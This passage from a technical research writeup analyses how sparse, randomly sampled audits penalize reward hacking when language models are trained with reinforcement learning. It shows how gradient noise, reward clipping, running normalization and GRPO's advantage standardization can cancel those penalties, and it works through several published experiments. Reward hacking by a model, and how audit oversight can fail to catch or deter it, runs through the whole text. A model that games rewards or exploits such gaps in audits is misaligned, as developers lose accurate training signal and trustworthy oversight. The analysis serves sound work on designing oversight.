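of which the audit lottery accounts for $L^2hm(1-p)/p$. This is the earlier lottery term multiplied by $m$. Because $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ lies between zero and $m$, the variance in the running example is between 100 and 105 times that of a full audit.

Estimating the gradient's direction takes more answers than estimating the average penalty. If all hacks had the same $s$, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ would equal $m$ and the earlier figure of about 200,000 answers would apply. Real hacks differ in their prompts, wording and code, so their gradients partly cancel. If $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ were a tenth of $m$, reducing the relative error to 10% would take about two million answers with sparse audits and about 20,000 with a full audit.

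A baseline that depends only on the prompt can't remove the audit lottery. It can allow for a prompt's difficulty, and even for how often the policy hacks on that prompt. But the audit draw comes after the policy has written its answer, and the baseline $b(x)$ is a constant by then. Subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big((r - b(x))\,s \mid x, y\big) = \lVert s\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x, y) = \lVert s\rVert^2\,H L^2\,\frac{1-p}{p},$$

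where $r$ is the reward after the audit and $H$ is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, a hack in the running example has an advantage of +1 or −199. With a baseline of −1, exactly its expected reward, the advantage is +2 or −198. The gap is 200 either way. Methods that do shrink the lottery choose more carefully which answers to audit, or predict the missing verdicts.

In PPO the baseline comes from a value network, which is trained on the same noisy rewards. If the network predicts a reward near zero, a caught hack produces a squared error of almost 40,000, while any other answer produces one of about 1 at most. A caught hack can therefore make the network's predictions jump, which adds noise to the advantages of other answers.

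### Most updates reinforce hacks

The probability that a batch of 256 answers contains no caught hack is $(1 - 0.0005)^{256}$, or about 88%. About 11% of batches contain exactly one, and fewer than 1% contain more.

With a baseline of zero, the advantages of all the hacks in a batch would sum to about −13 under a full audit, and usually to between −6 and −20. Under sparse audits, they sum to about +13 in a batch without a catch and about −186 in a batch with one. Most updates therefore reinforce hacking, while about one in eight discourages it about 15 times as strongly as a full audit would. Catches are also irregular, and the chance that 20 batches in a row contain none is about 8%.

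In a short run, the total penalty can vary widely by chance. About five catches are expected in 40 batches, but at a constant hack rate, about 11% of such runs would have two or fewer, for a total penalty of at most 400, and about 15% would have eight or more, for a total of at least 1,600. A full audit would impose about 1,024.

The number of catches also depends on how common hacks are:

| Hack rate | Hacks per batch | Batches with no catch | Average batches per catch | Answers for 10% precision |
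|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 99.7% | 391 | 10 million |
| 1% | 2.6 | 97.5% | 39 | 1 million |
| 5% | 12.8 | 88% | 7.8 | 200,000 |
| 20% | 51 | 60% | 2.0 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 128 | 28% | 0.8 | 20,000 |

The scheme is partly self-correcting because catches become more frequent as hacks spread. At a hack rate of 50%, only about 28% of batches contain no catch. But the correction takes effect only after hacking has become common, and a policy that hacks on half its answers may already have lost some of its ability to solve the problems properly.

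At a hack rate of 0.1%, a full audit would find a hack about every four batches, but the sampled audits catch one only about every 390 batches, so training depends on isolated catches. The variance is roughly proportional to $h$, so the absolute noise is lower than at higher hack rates, but the average penalty falls faster than the standard deviation.

A new kind of hack starts out rare. On average the policy produces 100 examples of it before the first is caught, whatever the batch size, and there is a 5% chance that it produces 300 without any being caught. Every uncaught example earns the full reward. Whether the hack becomes established before the first catch depends on the learning rate and on how strongly each reward raises the probability of similar hacks.

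### Larger batches or smaller steps

A developer can reduce the noise by using larger batches or a lower learning rate. Moving the parameters a given distance along the average gradient takes a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. With $N$ answers per batch, each step adds noise with variance proportional to $\eta^2/N$, so the variance accumulated over that distance is proportional to $\eta/N$. To bring the penalty's noise down to the level of a full audit, the developer can multiply the batch size by 105, or divide the learning rate by 105 and take 105 times as many steps.

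Both require the same number of answers. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 answers each would grow from 256,000 answers to about 27 million. At an audit probability of 1%, that means about 269,000 audits, slightly more than the 256,000 needed to audit every answer in the original run. The developer would save no audits and would generate 105 times as much text.

In practice a developer would accept some extra noise, and other parts of the gradient are noisy anyway, so a factor well below 105 might be enough. A larger batch makes single updates less extreme, because it contains more catches and each catch has less weight in the average. A smaller learning rate keeps the pattern of many small pushes and one large opposite push, but makes every push small enough that the policy changes little between catches.

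### Damage to good answers

A model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a push against one answer moves others too. If a plain gradient step includes a caught hack $y$ with advantage $A$, that hack changes the log-probability of another answer $y'$ by about

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\,A\; s(y)\cdot s(y').$$

When the two answers' gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a negative advantage on one answer makes both less likely. A hack and a real solution may share their formatting, opening sentences and most of their code. Training on the hack with an advantage of −199 then lowers the real solution's probability 199 times as much as an advantage of −1 would.

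Some of this damage would also occur under a full audit. Using equations without sampling noise, Moya and colleagues show that a correction against audited hacks also lowers the probability of correct answers whenever the gradients of the hack and correct-answer probabilities have a positive product. In one of their experiments, on a small decision problem with a neural network policy, the plain correction at first reduced both hacks and correct answers.

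Li and colleagues used 864 prompts with four answers each to estimate two gradients for a language model in their LeetCode environment, one that raises hacking and one that raises correct answers. The cosine between them was 0.50, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. A step directly against hacking therefore also works against correct answers. Correct programs in that environment can define their own test function, as hacks do, which may explain part of the overlap.

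Sparse auditing leaves the average side effect of the penalty unchanged but adds random side effects. A full audit penalizes about 13 hacks per batch, so the peculiarities of any one hack have little effect on the update. When an audit catches only one hack, the update penalizes everything about that answer equally, including its variable names, its length and the subject of its prompt. These accidental effects average out over many catches, but a run of 40 batches has only about five catches.

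### Rare events in earlier research

Reinforcement learning researchers studied rare, damaging events long before anyone trained language models this way. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) considers events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a failed link in a computer network or a gust of wind that overturns a robot. An agent that experiences such events only at their natural frequency needs very many samples to learn how much they reduce its reward.

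Their solution requires a simulator in which the researcher can change the event's probability. Suppose links fail in 1% of cases and the simulator raises this to 50%. The algorithm multiplies each outcome with a failure by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and each outcome without one by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, which keeps the average correct. The algorithm also adjusts the simulated probability during learning, so that failures occur in proportion to their share of the total expected reward or cost.

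In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) extended the approach from evaluating a fixed policy to improving one. Their algorithm optimizes the policy and the distribution of simulated conditions together. They proved that it converges to a locally optimal policy, and in their experiments it learned better and faster than an ordinary policy-gradient method. Their example of a rare event is unusual wind that can crash a helicopter.

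Scaled audit penalties use the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. The simulator makes the important event more frequent, so its weight falls below 1. Auditing 1% of answers makes the important event less frequent than under a full audit, so its weight rises to 100. A developer can't change how often gusts of wind occur in nature, but can raise the audit probability at any time by paying for more audits.

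Policy-gradient methods can perform worse when important events are rarer, even if the total number of those events stays the same. Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, trained agents to choose a partner for a joint task. At each step, the agent had probability $p$ of meeting a partner who might cooperate, and otherwise received nothing whatever it did. Episodes lasted up to $100/p$ steps, so a full-length episode had an average of 100 possible partners for any $p$.

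With $p = 1$, PPO earned close to the maximum reward of 50. With $p = 0.1$, its average reward fell to 35.7 with a large neural network and 24.9 with a small one. An evolutionary method, which compares whole episodes and uses no gradients, still reached 46.2 at $p = 0.1$. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute PPO's decline to the many learning steps that had no reward to learn from.

Their experiment didn't enlarge the rare rewards, so it doesn't test scaling directly. The audit problem is also harder in one respect, because every hack looks like a success in a batch where none is caught. That gives PPO wrong information, whereas a step without a potential partner gave it none.

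### Heavy tails and noise measured in training

Ordinary policy gradients already contain outliers. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) measured them by kurtosis while PPO learned eight simulated robot-control tasks. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and rises when rare extreme values account for much of the variance. The kurtosis of the gradient norms increased during training.

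To find the cause, Garg and colleagues examined the first update on each new batch, when the probability ratios are still 1. Dividing the gradients by their advantages removed the heavy tails, so the advantages were responsible. The extreme values were mainly negative advantages, which the researchers link to a value network that overestimated the returns from actions that turned out badly. Limiting large negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved the agent's performance on five of the eight tasks. They also interpret PPO's standard clipping rules as a remedy for heavy tails.

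The scaled penalty has far more extreme outliers than a normal distribution. In the running example its kurtosis is about 2,000, compared with 18 for the penalty under a full audit. It isn't heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense, since it can never exceed 200. Its average does settle down, but only over many times 2,000 answers, because a catch occurs only once in 2,000. In the robot tasks, many of the outliers reflected errors in the value network, and training could do without them. But a caught hack's outlier carries the penalty for about 99 other hacks that escaped.

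In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in language-model training. They sorted prompts by how much the rewards varied across sampled answers and measured the gradient from each group. The part of the gradient that comes from rewards grew steadily with the variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality explains this growth because it bounds the length of that part by a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards.

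Wang and colleagues treat high reward variance as a sign of a useful prompt. Their filter ranks the prompts in a batch by variance and keeps just enough of the top ones to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Such a filter would not work with scaled penalties. In the group of eight from the previous sections, a catch raises the variance of the rewards from 0.21 to about 4,960. That group would then account for more than 99% of the variance in a batch of 32 prompts, and a filter set to keep 90% would discard the other 31.

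Li and colleagues measured the noise from audits directly in the LeetCode environment. Their audit rule could check some of a group's accepted answers and skip others. The penalty was unscaled, and the audit rate was 20%. They shuffled the advantages at random among the hacks within each group, which changes which hack receives the penalty but not the total push on hacks. They recorded how far each version of the update pointed in the direction that makes hacking more likely.

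Shuffling changed this quantity by 2.2 times its average size. The change was 0.85 times the average in a second set of batches, which avoided a mismatch between how the model sampled its answers and how the researchers computed the gradients. So the choice among similar hacks mattered about as much as everything else in the update combined. If the developer audits whole groups, every hack in a group gets the same penalty and this source of noise disappears. Li and colleagues did not establish how much the noise affects the final result of training.

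At the start of the researchers' Countdown-Code runs with scaled penalties, the variance formula gives about 4.4 times the variance of a full audit, compared with 105 times in the running example. The researchers still attribute the accuracy lost with unbiased corrections in those runs to the randomness of the estimates and the way they allocated the audits.

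## Clipping and rescaling the reward

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. With limits of −10 and 10, a reward of 1 stays the same and a reward of −199 becomes −10. In the running example, clipping removes 189 of the penalty's 200 points, so hacking again increases the expected reward.

### Clipped rewards in Atari agents

Reward clipping became common through research on video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the future reward of each possible action, on seven Atari games. Score scales differ greatly between these games, so during training every positive reward was set to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This limited the size of the errors the network learned from and made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. The paper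 acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Later DQN agents clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect on whole-number rewards.

### The audit probability that clipping requires

Suppose the training code clips rewards to between $-C$ and $C$, where $C$ is at least 1, and the scaled penalty is large enough to reach the lower limit. A hack then receives 1 if it escapes and $-C$ if an audit catches it, so its expected reward is

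$$(1-p) - pC = 1 - p(1+C).$$

An honest failure receives 0, so hacking is unprofitable only if

$$p > \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

The nominal penalty doesn't appear in this condition. With $C = 10$, the expected reward of a hack in the running example rises from −1 to 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. Raising the penalty from 200 to 2,000 wouldn't change that result.

Under the full audit, a hack receives −1. To give a hack the same expected reward when rewards are clipped, the audit probability must be $2/(1+C)$, twice the break-even probability. At that probability, the scaled penalty of $2/p$ brings the reward for a caught hack to exactly $-C$, so clipping has no effect.

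| Limit $C$ | Expected reward of a hack at $p$ = 1% | $p$ at which hacking breaks even | $p$ at which clipping has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.98 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | +0.89 | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| 50 | +0.49 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 199 | −1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

With a limit of 10, breaking even takes about 23 audits per batch instead of 2.6. At ten minutes of expert time per audit, auditing the 1,000-step run would take almost 3,900 hours instead of 427. If the audits also missed half of the hacks they examined, the break-even audit probability would double to 18.2%.

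Clipping still distorts training when answers are compared within a group. In the earlier group of eight, clipping at −10 gives the hack an average centered advantage of +0.65 and the real solution +0.76, instead of −1 and +1. Training would therefore promote the hack almost as strongly as the real solution.

Clipping matters less when audits are frequent. At the 28% audit rate in Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code experiments, a limit of 10 would not have changed a caught hack's reward of −5.94. But a limit of 1 would have raised the expected reward of a hack from −0.80 to 0.44.

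### Clipping before or after the penalty

The damage occurs only if the code clips the reward after subtracting the penalty. Let $r$ be the cheap reward and $D$ the scaled penalty, which is zero unless an audit catches a hack. The two possible orders are

$$\text{clip}(r) - D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{clip}(r - D).$$

With limits of −10 and 10, a caught hack in the running example receives 1 − 200 = −199 if clipping happens before the audit penalty is subtracted, and −10 if it happens after. Clipping before the subtraction keeps the reward linear in the audit draw, so the proof that sparse audits give the correct expected gradient still holds, with the reward before the penalty replaced by its clipped value.

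Clipping the reward model's scores before applying the penalty can strengthen deterrence. Reward models sometimes produce extreme scores, and a hack that scores 60 would still net 58 after an average penalty of 2. If the code clips scores to between −1 and 1, a hack can gain at most 2 over any other answer, so any penalty above $2/p$ is enough to deter it.

The order of clipping and adding the penalty depends on where the developer adds the penalty. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, includes a trainer for RLOO, a method related to REINFORCE. Mintlify's *RLOO Trainer* documents a setting that clips rewards to a chosen range before the trainer computes advantages. This clipping is off by default. The user can set the two limits separately, and a range of −200 to 10, for example, would cap high positive rewards while keeping the full penalty.

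OpenRLHF, another training library, has an option to normalize a reward model's scores. In an example in the *RL Training Guide*, this option is set on the separate server that runs the reward model, so a penalty that the trainer adds later would not be normalized. Users can also supply their own reward function in Python. If that function performs the audit and subtracts the penalty, the trainer receives −199 as an ordinary reward, and any later clipping applies to it. A developer can check a particular setup by submitting a test answer with a reward of −199 and recording the number that enters the advantage calculation.

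### Dividing by a running standard deviation

Some training code has no fixed limits and instead divides rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, analyzed this kind of rescaling for the targets that a value network learns to predict. Applied to a reward $r$, their update rule is

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta r, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta r^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \nu - \mu^2,$$

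where $\mu$ is the running mean, $\sigma$ the running standard deviation and $\beta$ the weight of the newest reward. The code then replaces $r$ with $(r-\mu)/\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the estimate reflects roughly the last 10,000 answers, or 39 batches in the running example.

Suppose a quarter of all answers are accepted and no audit has caught a hack for a long time, so that $\sigma$ is 0.43. A single reward of −199 raises $\sigma$ to 2.04. Rewards for later answers, including real solutions, then have about a fifth of their previous effect. It takes about 180 batches for $\sigma$ to return to within 10% of its old value.

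If the code updates $\sigma$ before dividing, the penalty also shrinks itself by raising the $\sigma$ it is divided by. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a value normalized in this order lies between $\pm\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, whatever the data, or about ±100 for $\beta = 0.0001$. On the scale of the rewards before the catch, the penalized reward of −199 becomes about −42, so the expected reward of a hack is 0.99 − 0.42 = 0.57. Even an unlimited penalty could not lower the penalized reward below about −43 on that scale. The division therefore acts like clipping with $C = 43$, and deterrence requires an audit probability above about 2.3%.

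These figures apply when catches are far apart. At a hack rate of 5%, an audit catches a hack about once in 2,000 answers, which keeps $\sigma$ around 4.5. The code divides penalties and ordinary rewards by similar numbers, so penalties keep most of their deterrent effect, but ordinary rewards have only a tenth of the effect they would have without penalties. If the policy learns to hack less, catches become rarer, $\sigma$ falls between them, and the next penalty deters less. The problem is worse when the code uses the standard deviation of a single group or batch, because the caught hack is one of only a few answers.

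### What agents learn from clipped rewards

The Atari game Pitfall resembles the audit problem with the signs reversed. Small losses, some of only one point, are common, while gains of 2,000 to 5,000 points are rare. Clipping makes a one-point loss count as much as a gain of thousands. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that this made learning nearly impossible in one stage of their method. Learning succeeded when they instead multiplied all rewards by 0.001, which preserved their relative sizes. In that stage, however, the agents practised from points along recorded successful games, starting just before a reward, so they encountered the large gains more often than an ordinary learner would.

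Multiplying all rewards by a constant also preserves deterrence. If the developer divided every reward in the running example by 200, an accepted answer would receive 0.005, a caught hack about −1, and the average hack −0.005. With plain gradient steps, this is the same as dividing the learning rate by 200, but other algorithms can respond differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) multiplied rewards by various constants in simulated robot tasks, using an algorithm that learns the values of actions. The effects were sometimes large but inconsistent, and in one task the agent failed to learn with factors below 0.01.

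*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik et al., 2017) compares DQN with a human player and attributes many of the games in which the human did better to reward clipping. In Private Eye, an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer an action worth 25,000 points to one worth 10. The paper's own agents use $\text{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which turns these rewards into about 10.1 and 2.4, so the larger reward is only about four times the smaller one.

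Taking the logarithm of the reward would not preserve the effect of a scaled penalty. It turns −199 into −5.3 and 1 into 0.69, so a hack in the running example would have an expected reward of 0.99 × 0.69 − 0.01 × 5.3 = 0.63. The ranking becomes wrong because the same hack sometimes receives 1 and sometimes −199, and the logarithm shrinks the rare large value much more than the common small one before training averages them.

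Transformed value functions have the same weakness. de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2019), in *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this technique, which Pohlen and colleagues had developed for DQN, because clipping gives a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100 in Ms. Pac-Man the same reward. The agent receives raw rewards, but its network learns values compressed by the function

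$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z.$$

In their earlier experiments, described in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent with transformed values beat one with clipped rewards in five of six games. The exception was Pong, where clipping has no effect because the rewards already lie between −1 and 1. But with their setting of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $h$ turns −199 into −15.1 and 1 into 0.42, so a hack would still average about 0.27, more than the 0 for an honest failure.

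van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a different replacement for clipping, called PopArt. It normalizes the value network's targets with the running mean and standard deviation described above. Whenever these statistics change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in original units stay the same. On 57 Atari games, an agent with PopArt and unclipped rewards did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32, and the median difference in scores was close to zero.

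The clipped and PopArt agents had similar overall scores but behaved very differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, although ghosts are worth many more points, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt them. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher by shooting at everything that moved. The PopArt agent went straight for a valuable mothership, which earned points quickly but fewer in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that clipping makes an agent pursue frequent rewards instead of a large total. This can help in a game, but it favors hacking when audits are sparse, because a hack earns a positive reward 99 times for every penalty.

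PopArt could help a PPO value network learn from rewards of −199. To keep the penalty intact, the developer would have to compute the policy's advantages in original units, because normalizing them would again divide the penalty by the running standard deviation.

### The case for clipping

Clipping was originally meant to let many games share one learning rate, which matters little when a developer trains one model and can choose its settings. A better reason to clip is to protect the network from very large updates. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN without clipping, typical gradient lengths differed between games by more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt reduced it to less than two.

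"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tested PopArt on rare large targets. A small network learned to output numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Without normalization, the best learning rate was low enough to handle these examples, so the network learned slowly from all the others. With PopArt, the best learning rate was ten times as high and the errors were much smaller. The inputs showed when the large target was coming, whereas nothing in an answer shows whether an audit will catch it.

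Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, give evidence that clipping protects the value network (the critic). They used PPO to train simulated robots to reach a target position and stay there. The reward included a penalty proportional to squared speed, so a few very fast movements produced extreme penalties. They capped only this term.

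| Speed penalty | Two-link pendulum: time on target | Pendulum: critic's mean squared error | Robot arm: time on target | Arm: critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87 s | 320 | 14.58 s | 0.495 |
| Uncapped | 0.018 s | 26,500,000 | 0.008 s | 1,090 |
| Capped | 5.72 s | 1,040 | 9.46 s | 149 |

These figures come from one training run per setting, but runs with five random seeds showed the same benefit from the cap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clipping keeps rare extreme samples from dominating the critic's training. Garg and colleagues also got gains from limiting large negative advantages, which is consistent with that conclusion.

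Both robots, however, did best without the speed penalty. A robot that moves too fast overshoots the target and loses position reward, so the policy could learn to brake from that reward alone. A hack has no second source of negative feedback, because it passes the routine reward check every time. Capping the audit penalty would make the critic's task easier by removing the only negative feedback against hacking.

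With PPO, a developer can instead clip rewards only for the critic and compute the policy's advantages from the unclipped rewards. The expected gradient stays correct as long as the critic makes its predictions before the audit and the advantage uses the answer's actual reward. Some PPO settings replace part of that reward with the critic's predictions, and clipping would then affect the policy's training too. GRPO has no critic, so this reason for clipping doesn't apply to it.

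## Comparing answers within a group and dividing by their spread

The original form of GRPO divides each centered advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A caught hack raises that standard deviation almost in proportion to its penalty, so the division cancels most of the inverse-probability scaling. With eight answers per prompt, no advantage can fall below −2.47, however large the penalty.

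For example, in the earlier group of eight, with one real solution, one hack and six failures, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.46 if the hack goes undetected and 70.4 if an audit catches it.

| Answer | Standardized advantage if the hack escapes (99%) | If an audit catches it (1%) | Average | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | +1.62 | −2.47 | +1.58 | −1.87 |
| Real solution | +1.62 | +0.37 | +1.61 | +1.87 |
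| Each failure | −0.54 | +0.35 | −0.53 | 0 |

The average centered advantages for this group matched those under a full audit, but with standardized advantages, training promotes the hack almost as strongly as the real solution. The rare update that contains a catch also barely distinguishes the real solution from a failure. The real solution's advantage is only 0.014 higher, compared with 2.16 when the hack escapes.

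### How far an advantage can fall

Let $r_i$ be the reward of answer $i$ in a group of $K$ answers, $\bar r$ the group's mean reward and $e_i = r_i - \bar r$ the centered advantage. The standardized advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{e_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e_j^2 .$$

Li and colleagues prove in Lemma 2 that $|A_i|$ is at most $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$ in every group whose rewards are not all equal. The centered advantages add up to zero, so $e_i$ is minus the sum of the other $K-1$ values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of $K-1$ numbers is at most $K-1$ times the sum of their squares. Therefore

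$$e_i^2 \;\le\; (K-1)\sum_{j\neq i} e_j^2 \;=\; (K-1)\left[(K-1)\sigma^2 - e_i^2\right].$$

Collecting the terms in $e_i^2$ gives $K e_i^2 \le (K-1)^2\sigma^2$. Dividing by $K\sigma^2$ and taking the square root then gives the bound, which is $7/\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.47, for $K = 8$. An answer reaches the bound exactly when all the other rewards in its group are equal. Many programs add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, which can only make the advantages smaller in magnitude.

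Proposition 3 in the same paper gives the limit for a very large penalty. Suppose one caught hack has reward $R$, far below zero, and the other rewards are of ordinary size. The group mean is then close to $R/K$, so the caught hack lies about $(K-1)|R|/K$ below the mean and every other answer about $|R|/K$ above it. The standard deviation is close to $|R|/\sqrt{K}$. Dividing by it cancels $|R|$, so the caught hack's advantage tends to $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$ and every other advantage tends to $+1/\sqrt{K}$, which is +0.35 for eight answers. Any hack in the group that escaped the audit also receives this positive advantage.

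Even a moderate penalty brings the advantage close to its limit. In the group of eight above, a caught hack's advantage is −1.87 for a reward of −1, −2.46 for a reward of −10, and −2.47 for a reward of −199.

Some programs divide the sum of squares by $K$ instead of $K-1$ when computing the standard deviation. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) derives the bound for this version, $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 2.65 for eight answers. The other advantages then tend to $1/\sqrt{K-1}$, or 0.38. The two versions differ by a constant factor, so they lead to the same conclusions about deterrence.

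Li, Tian and colleagues also show that replacing the mean with a more robust center, such as a median, doesn't solve the problem. If the program subtracts a center that stays put and divides all the differences by one number, either the extreme answer's advantage grows without limit or the differences among the other answers shrink toward zero. To avoid this, they pass each reward's distance from the center through a function that levels off at a chosen limit, and then divide. That suits a corrupted reward, which training should ignore. But a scaled penalty is supposed to be extreme, and the function would weaken it just as reward clipping does.

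### The audit probability that standardization requires

Suppose a group contains one hack and seven failures. If the hack escapes, its advantage is +2.47. If an audit catches it and its reward falls below that of the failures, its advantage is −2.47. Its expected advantage is therefore

$$(1-p)\times 2.47 - p\times 2.47 = (1-2p)\times 2.47 .$$

The expected advantage is +2.43 at an audit probability of 1% and −2.47 under a full audit. It becomes negative only if $p$ is above 50%. The size of the penalty doesn't appear in the formula because rewards of −0.01 and −199 produce the same advantages in this group.

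Accepted answers from other attempts lower the threshold. If $k$ answers in the group pass the cheap check, including the hack, and the rest fail, a hack that escapes has the advantage

$$\alpha_k = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}} .$$

No penalty, however large, can make the expected advantage negative unless $p$ exceeds $\alpha_k / \big(\alpha_k + (K-1)/\sqrt{K}\big)$. The following values are for eight answers, only one of which is a hack.

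| Accepted answers, including the hack | Advantage of a hack that escapes | Audit probability at which hacking breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | 50% |
| 2 | +1.62 | 40% |
| 4 | +0.94 | 27% |
| 7 | +0.35 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% |

In the row with four accepted answers, the group contains one hack, three correct answers and four failures. The 27% threshold assumes a very large penalty. Under the running example's rule, which sets the penalty at $2/p$, the threshold is about 28%.

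When all eight answers are accepted, a hack that escapes detection has zero advantage because its reward equals the group mean, so any chance of being caught makes its expected advantage negative. The threshold is highest on prompts that the policy rarely solves, where a hack may be the only accepted answer and honest attempts compete with it least.

Larger groups help only a little. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the group size, reaching 3.75 for 16 answers and 7.9 for 64. But the advantage of a lone hack that escapes the audit grows at the same rate, so its threshold stays at 50%. If half the group is accepted, lowering the threshold for a single hack to 1% would take about 9,800 answers per prompt.

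The loss of information is clearest in groups of two. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that standardizing two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. The better answer always gets +0.71 and the worse one −0.71.

### Several hacks in one group

A group may contain several hacks, and audits catch only some of them. Li and colleagues work through such a case using the rewards from their Countdown-Code experiments. The group has four hacks, each with a reward of 1.2, and four failures, each with a reward of 0.2. The developer audits each accepted answer with 28% probability, and a caught hack gets a reward of −5.94 instead of 1.2.

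They measure the push on hacks as the sum of the hacks' advantages divided by the group size. A positive value means that the advantages favor hacking. The push for each number of catches follows from the rewards:

| Hacks caught | Probability | Push, standardized | Push, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.468 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.083 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.212 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.330 | −1.09 |
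| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 | −1.54 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.25 |

With centered advantages, the scaled penalty exactly matches the full audit's average effect of −0.25. With standardized advantages, a full audit gives −0.468, but the scaled penalty slightly favors hacking on average.

With centered advantages, each additional catch lowers the push by the same amount, 0.45, so groups with many catches compensate for groups with none and the average stays correct. With standardized advantages, the first catch lowers the push by 0.55 and each later one by only 0.12 to 0.14. If audits catch one of the four hacks, that hack's advantage is −2.42, but the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, more than the +0.17 of the honest failures.

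The scaled penalty still does much better than no audit, which gives +0.468. In this group, it also does better than auditing all four hacks together with a probability of 28% and giving each the unscaled reward of −0.8, which gives +0.206. The audit probability here is high enough for bounded penalties to offset most of the reward for hacking.

At low audit probabilities almost nothing is left of the effect. Proposition 7 of Li and colleagues states that, for a group with $h$ hacks and independent audits, the expected push differs from the push without audits by at most

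$$2\,C\,\big(1-(1-p)^h\big) \;\le\; 2\,C\,h\,p, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{h(K-h)(K-1)}{K^3}} .$$

The constant $C$ is the largest push of either sign that standardized advantages can produce in the group. The factor in brackets is the probability that audits catch at least one hack. The push changes only if they do, and then it can move at most from $+C$ to $-C$. This bound holds for any penalty, even one that grows as $p$ falls, so the expected push tends to its unaudited value as $p$ approaches zero.

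With four hacks, four failures and an audit probability of 1%, audits can lower the push by at most 0.037, from +0.468 to +0.431. Scaling the change in an audited group's standardized advantages, rather than the reward, avoids this limit.

### The reward for a caught hack

In the running example, the target for a hack is −1. Because answers are compared within a group, giving a caught hack 0 is a poor choice, though a developer might find it more natural to treat it like any other failed answer.

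Let $a$ be the reward for an accepted answer, $b$ the reward for a failure and $c$ the reward for a caught hack. Suppose every accepted answer in a group is a hack and the developer audits all of them. If $c = b$, all rewards in the group are equal and every advantage is zero, so the audit stops training from reinforcing these hacks but does not make them less likely. Hacks in unaudited groups still receive $a$ and have positive advantages, so the average advantage of hacks across such groups stays positive unless the developer audits every group.

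Li and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that setting $c = 2b - a$ exactly reverses every advantage in the group. This value, the reflected penalty, is −1 in the running example, −0.8 in Countdown-Code and −2.5 in the LeetCode environment. With four hacks and four failures in the running example, the hacks' centered advantage changes from +0.5 to −0.5 and the failures' from −0.5 to +0.5. A value of $c$ between $b$ and $a$ would weaken the reinforcement of hacks but leave their advantages positive.

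With centered advantages, a value below $2b - a$ reverses the push and enlarges it. With standardized advantages and no added constant in the denominator, every value below $b$ reverses the push without changing its size. If a developer completely audits a share $q$ of all-hack groups, the average push is therefore $(1-2q)$ times the push without audits. To reverse the average push, the developer has to audit more than half of these groups, because a larger penalty cannot make up for fewer audits.

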